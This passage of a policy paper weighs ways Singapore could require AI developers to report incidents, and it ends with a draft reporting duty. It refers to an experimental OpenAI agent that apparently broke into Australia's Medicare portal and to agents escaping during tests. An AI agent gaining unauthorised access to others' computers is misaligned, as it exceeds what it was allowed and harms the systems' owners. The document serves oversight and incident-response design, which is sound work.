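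The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, arguing that the companies are too rich for fines to matter. Criminal liability might make them more careful, but it would also give them a personal reason to keep quiet about an escape. A government that creates the offence therefore needs to decide at the same time what happens to a company that reports itself.

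### Four ways to get the information

A government outside the United States can try to obtain reports in four ways, and could combine them.

| Route | Whom it binds | How soon it could start | If a developer stays silent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Developers that sign | Within months | Bad publicity | Developers may agree only to vague terms |
| Statutory duty | Any developer the law names, including abroad | One to three years | A fine, if the developer has assets within reach | Staff to write and read reports |
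| Conditions on market or cloud access | Developers that sell in the country, or their cloud suppliers | Months for public contracts, years for a licence | Loss of customers | Developers may withhold their best models |
| Notification between states | Governments | Weeks through existing contacts, years for a treaty | Depends on the developer's home government | Little money, but much dependence on others |

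#### Voluntary agreement

Singapore is trying this route now, and it could soon produce something useful, such as a telephone number at CSA that every large developer agrees to call. OpenAI has offered to work with Australia on practical ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. The rapid review recommends that Australia accept offers like this and explore exchanging staff with developers.

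A written agreement would have helped in the Medicare case if OpenAI had kept to it. If the company had promised to call within a day and send the details later, it could not have used the excuse that it wanted to finish investigating first.

But an agreement covers only those who join it. Shanmugam attended a round table with officials from China, the United States, Australia and other countries, but Chee names only American companies as taking part, and not Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer can also leave an agreement if an incident is embarrassing enough, even though a government most needs it to stay at that point.

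#### A statutory duty

Parliament could add a section to the Cybersecurity Act that requires developers to report when their agents enter computers in Singapore. The section would have to state that the duty applies abroad, since the Act's existing powers leave this unclear. Changing the law would take time. The main parts of the Act's last amendment, passed in May 2024, started 17 months later.

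A legal duty to report could change how a developer with no assets in Singapore behaves, even though Singapore could not collect a fine from it. A large company's lawyers take a legal deadline more seriously than a minister's request, and breaking a foreign law can cause trouble with investors, insurers and government customers elsewhere. The duty might have no effect on a small or hostile developer, which would have much less to lose.

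For companies that Singapore can reach, the size of the fine affects the decision to report. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that an unreported incident will be discovered. The Act's basic maximum fine of S$100,000 then has an expected cost of S$10,000, probably less than the cost of dealing with the report. With a fine of 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, a developer that earns S$50 million there would face an expected cost of S$500,000.

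#### Conditions on access

Australia is combining a statutory duty to report with control over access to its market. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate there. A developer with all its staff in California would therefore have to report to keep its Australian customers.

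The condition has to apply to the company, not just to the products it sells. The model that entered the Medicare portal was experimental and for internal use, so a rule about models sold in Australia would not have covered it.

Singapore could start on a smaller scale without a new Act. Government agencies could write a notification clause into their contracts with developers. The Commissioner could perhaps also revise the code of practice so that CII owners buy only from developers that promise to report break-ins. A promise to warn the owner would fit easily within a code meant to protect CII, but requiring developers to warn every other organisation in Singapore might go beyond the Commissioner's power.

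A licence for cloud companies, such as the one in the Digital Infrastructure Bill, is less suitable. It could require a cloud company to report what it learned about a customer's agent. But a developer that tests its agents on its own machines in California would not need a cloud company in Singapore, and a cloud company might not be able to see what its customers' agents were doing.

A small market has limited bargaining power. Developers might delay or withhold their best models, which would matter to Singapore because its government already uses AI to find weaknesses in its own systems. Shanmugam acknowledged the problem when he said that every country now depended on the major technology companies, as AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports. Australia's review recommends gaining leverage by encouraging developers to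 do research, training and safety work in Australia. That would bring staff and assets under the jurisdiction of its courts, but a government competing for such investment may be reluctant to use the leverage.

#### Notification between states

The last possibility is for the developer to tell its own government, which then warns the government of the victim's country. There is a precedent in nuclear safety. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months, states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a government to notify other countries if a release of radiation may cross borders and affect them.

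National computer emergency response teams already exchange warnings, so governments could start with an informal arrangement. But it would work only if the developer's government knew about the incident. On the public facts, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in to the state, so the state would have had nothing to pass on. The arrangement therefore depends on better reporting rules in the countries where developers are based, above all the United States.

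### The December cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

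Other countries depended on what the United States chose to share. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the National Security Agency had three days earlier urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to the newer standards faster. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Singapore may have received a private briefing too, but it had no legal right to one.

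A bank in Singapore that read only the public statement would know that it should probably move to the newer standards sooner, but not which of its systems to move first.

The companies had a good reason to say so little, since naming the algorithms could have told attackers where to look. Telling 190 governments would have been about as risky. But two companies and one government decided whom to tell, and how soon a country was told depended on its relations with Washington.

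A duty to report break-ins would not have changed this, and the Commissioner could not have used the power to investigate incidents, because no agent had broken into anything. Australia's recommendation is wider. It covers "AI safety reporting" in general and mentions break-ins only as an example. Discoveries like this seem better suited to an agreement between states, under which the developer's government tells its partners what to protect and how soon, without explaining how the attack works.

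### Objections to a reporting duty

#### Open-weight models

A developer that has published a model's weights usually cannot see what other people do with them, so it has nothing to report. A reporting duty should therefore cover the developer's own agents and the models it hosts for customers, which it can observe. Moonshot would have to report if one of its agents escaped during a test, but not if someone downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and used it to attack a hospital.

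This probably gives developers only a small incentive to publish weights. They would have fewer incidents to report, but a reporting duty costs little compared with the income a developer gives up by letting anyone run its model.

#### Too many reports

If a developer's agents broke into 20 systems a year, authorities could easily read the 20 reports. If the duty to report also covered failed attempts, and those were a thousand times as common, there would be 20,000 reports. At half an hour each, reading them would take more than five people a full year.

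Near misses are still worth reporting, because a rise in failed attempts may come before a successful one. A quarterly summary would show the trend without making urgent reports harder to spot. CII owners already report their less serious incidents to CSA this way.

#### Leaked vulnerabilities

A report that explains how an agent broke into a system also shows others how to do it again. If the flaw is in a product that thousands of organisations use, leaking the report could do more damage than the original break-in. The early leak of two PHP flaws in October showed how little time defenders would have to respond.

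The first report can leave out the exploit. The system's owner needs to know which machine the agent entered and how to shut the agent out, and can get the technical details over a secure channel. CSA needs to know that a flaw exists and roughly how many organisations it might affect. If the flaw is in a commercial product, the maker also needs the details, since only it can write the patch.

#### Punishing honesty

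A developer that reports an escape gives prosecutors and claimants evidence against itself. If the law applies only to what a developer knows, a cynical company is safest knowing as little as possible. A deadline that started on discovery would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in.

The law therefore needs to protect honest reports and require developers to look for break-ins. Australia's review recommends exploring protections for these reports, similar to the existing limits on how the government can use information that victims share. A developer whose agents can reach the internet should also have to keep the agents' logs and check them for break-ins within a fixed time. Software can search billions of runs, too many to check by hand, for signs such as stolen passwords or commands run on a stranger's server.

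### A draft duty for Singapore

A workable reporting duty could use the same stages as existing reports under the Cybersecurity Act. It would bind developers of frontier models and cover models they have not released.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its own agent or a model it hosts helped someone gain unauthorised access to a computer that is in Singapore or belongs to an organisation there |
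| Log checks | The developer checks the logs of its own internet-connected agents within seven days of each run |
| Deadline | First report within 24 hours, a fuller one within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days after that |
| Recipient | CSA by telephone, and the owner of the computer if the developer can identify it |
| Content | Which computer, when, what the agent read, copied or changed, whether access is still possible, and an engineer to call |
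| Near misses | A quarterly summary to CSA |
| Protection | Prosecutors cannot use an honest report as evidence against the developer or employee who made it, but can use evidence they find elsewhere |
| Penalty | For late or false reports, up to S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher |

The trigger does not require harm. An agent that reads one file and leaves has still found a way in, and the developer cannot judge from outside how sensitive the system is. The developer also cannot know whether the system is critical information infrastructure (CII), because the list of CII is secret, so the same deadline has to apply to every computer.

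CII owners have two hours to report, but a developer may need longer to work out whose computer its agent entered and in which country. A 24-hour deadline seems a fair compromise. If the developer cannot identify the computer's owner, CSA may be able to, and the law should then require CSA to pass on the warning.

The report should go to a telephone line that someone answers at night, since OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for a day and a half. The people who answer also need to be able to recognise this kind of incident. PM&C found that Australia's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify an incident like this one.

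The protection should be narrow. A bank that loses money should still be able to sue, and the developer should still have to hand over its logs if a court orders it to. If the protection also covered the logs, a developer could make the best evidence unusable by attaching it to the report.

If the draft had applied to the Medicare case, with a Singapore agency as the victim, OpenAI would have had to check its logs by 26 June and telephone CSA within a day of finding the break-in. Even if the automated check had missed the break-in, OpenAI would have had to call by 13 August, four weeks before it sent its email.

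An attack by a customer is harder for the developer to recognise. If a criminal used a hosted model against a Singapore hospital, the developer might see only a series of technical questions and have no reason to suspect a real victim. The draft would not require the developer to monitor every customer for signs of an attack, because that would mean reading a great deal of innocent people's work. The developer would have to report once its misuse team had linked an account to a break-in. The hospital would often have told CSA by then, but the developer could still tell CSA which other organisations the same account had attacked.
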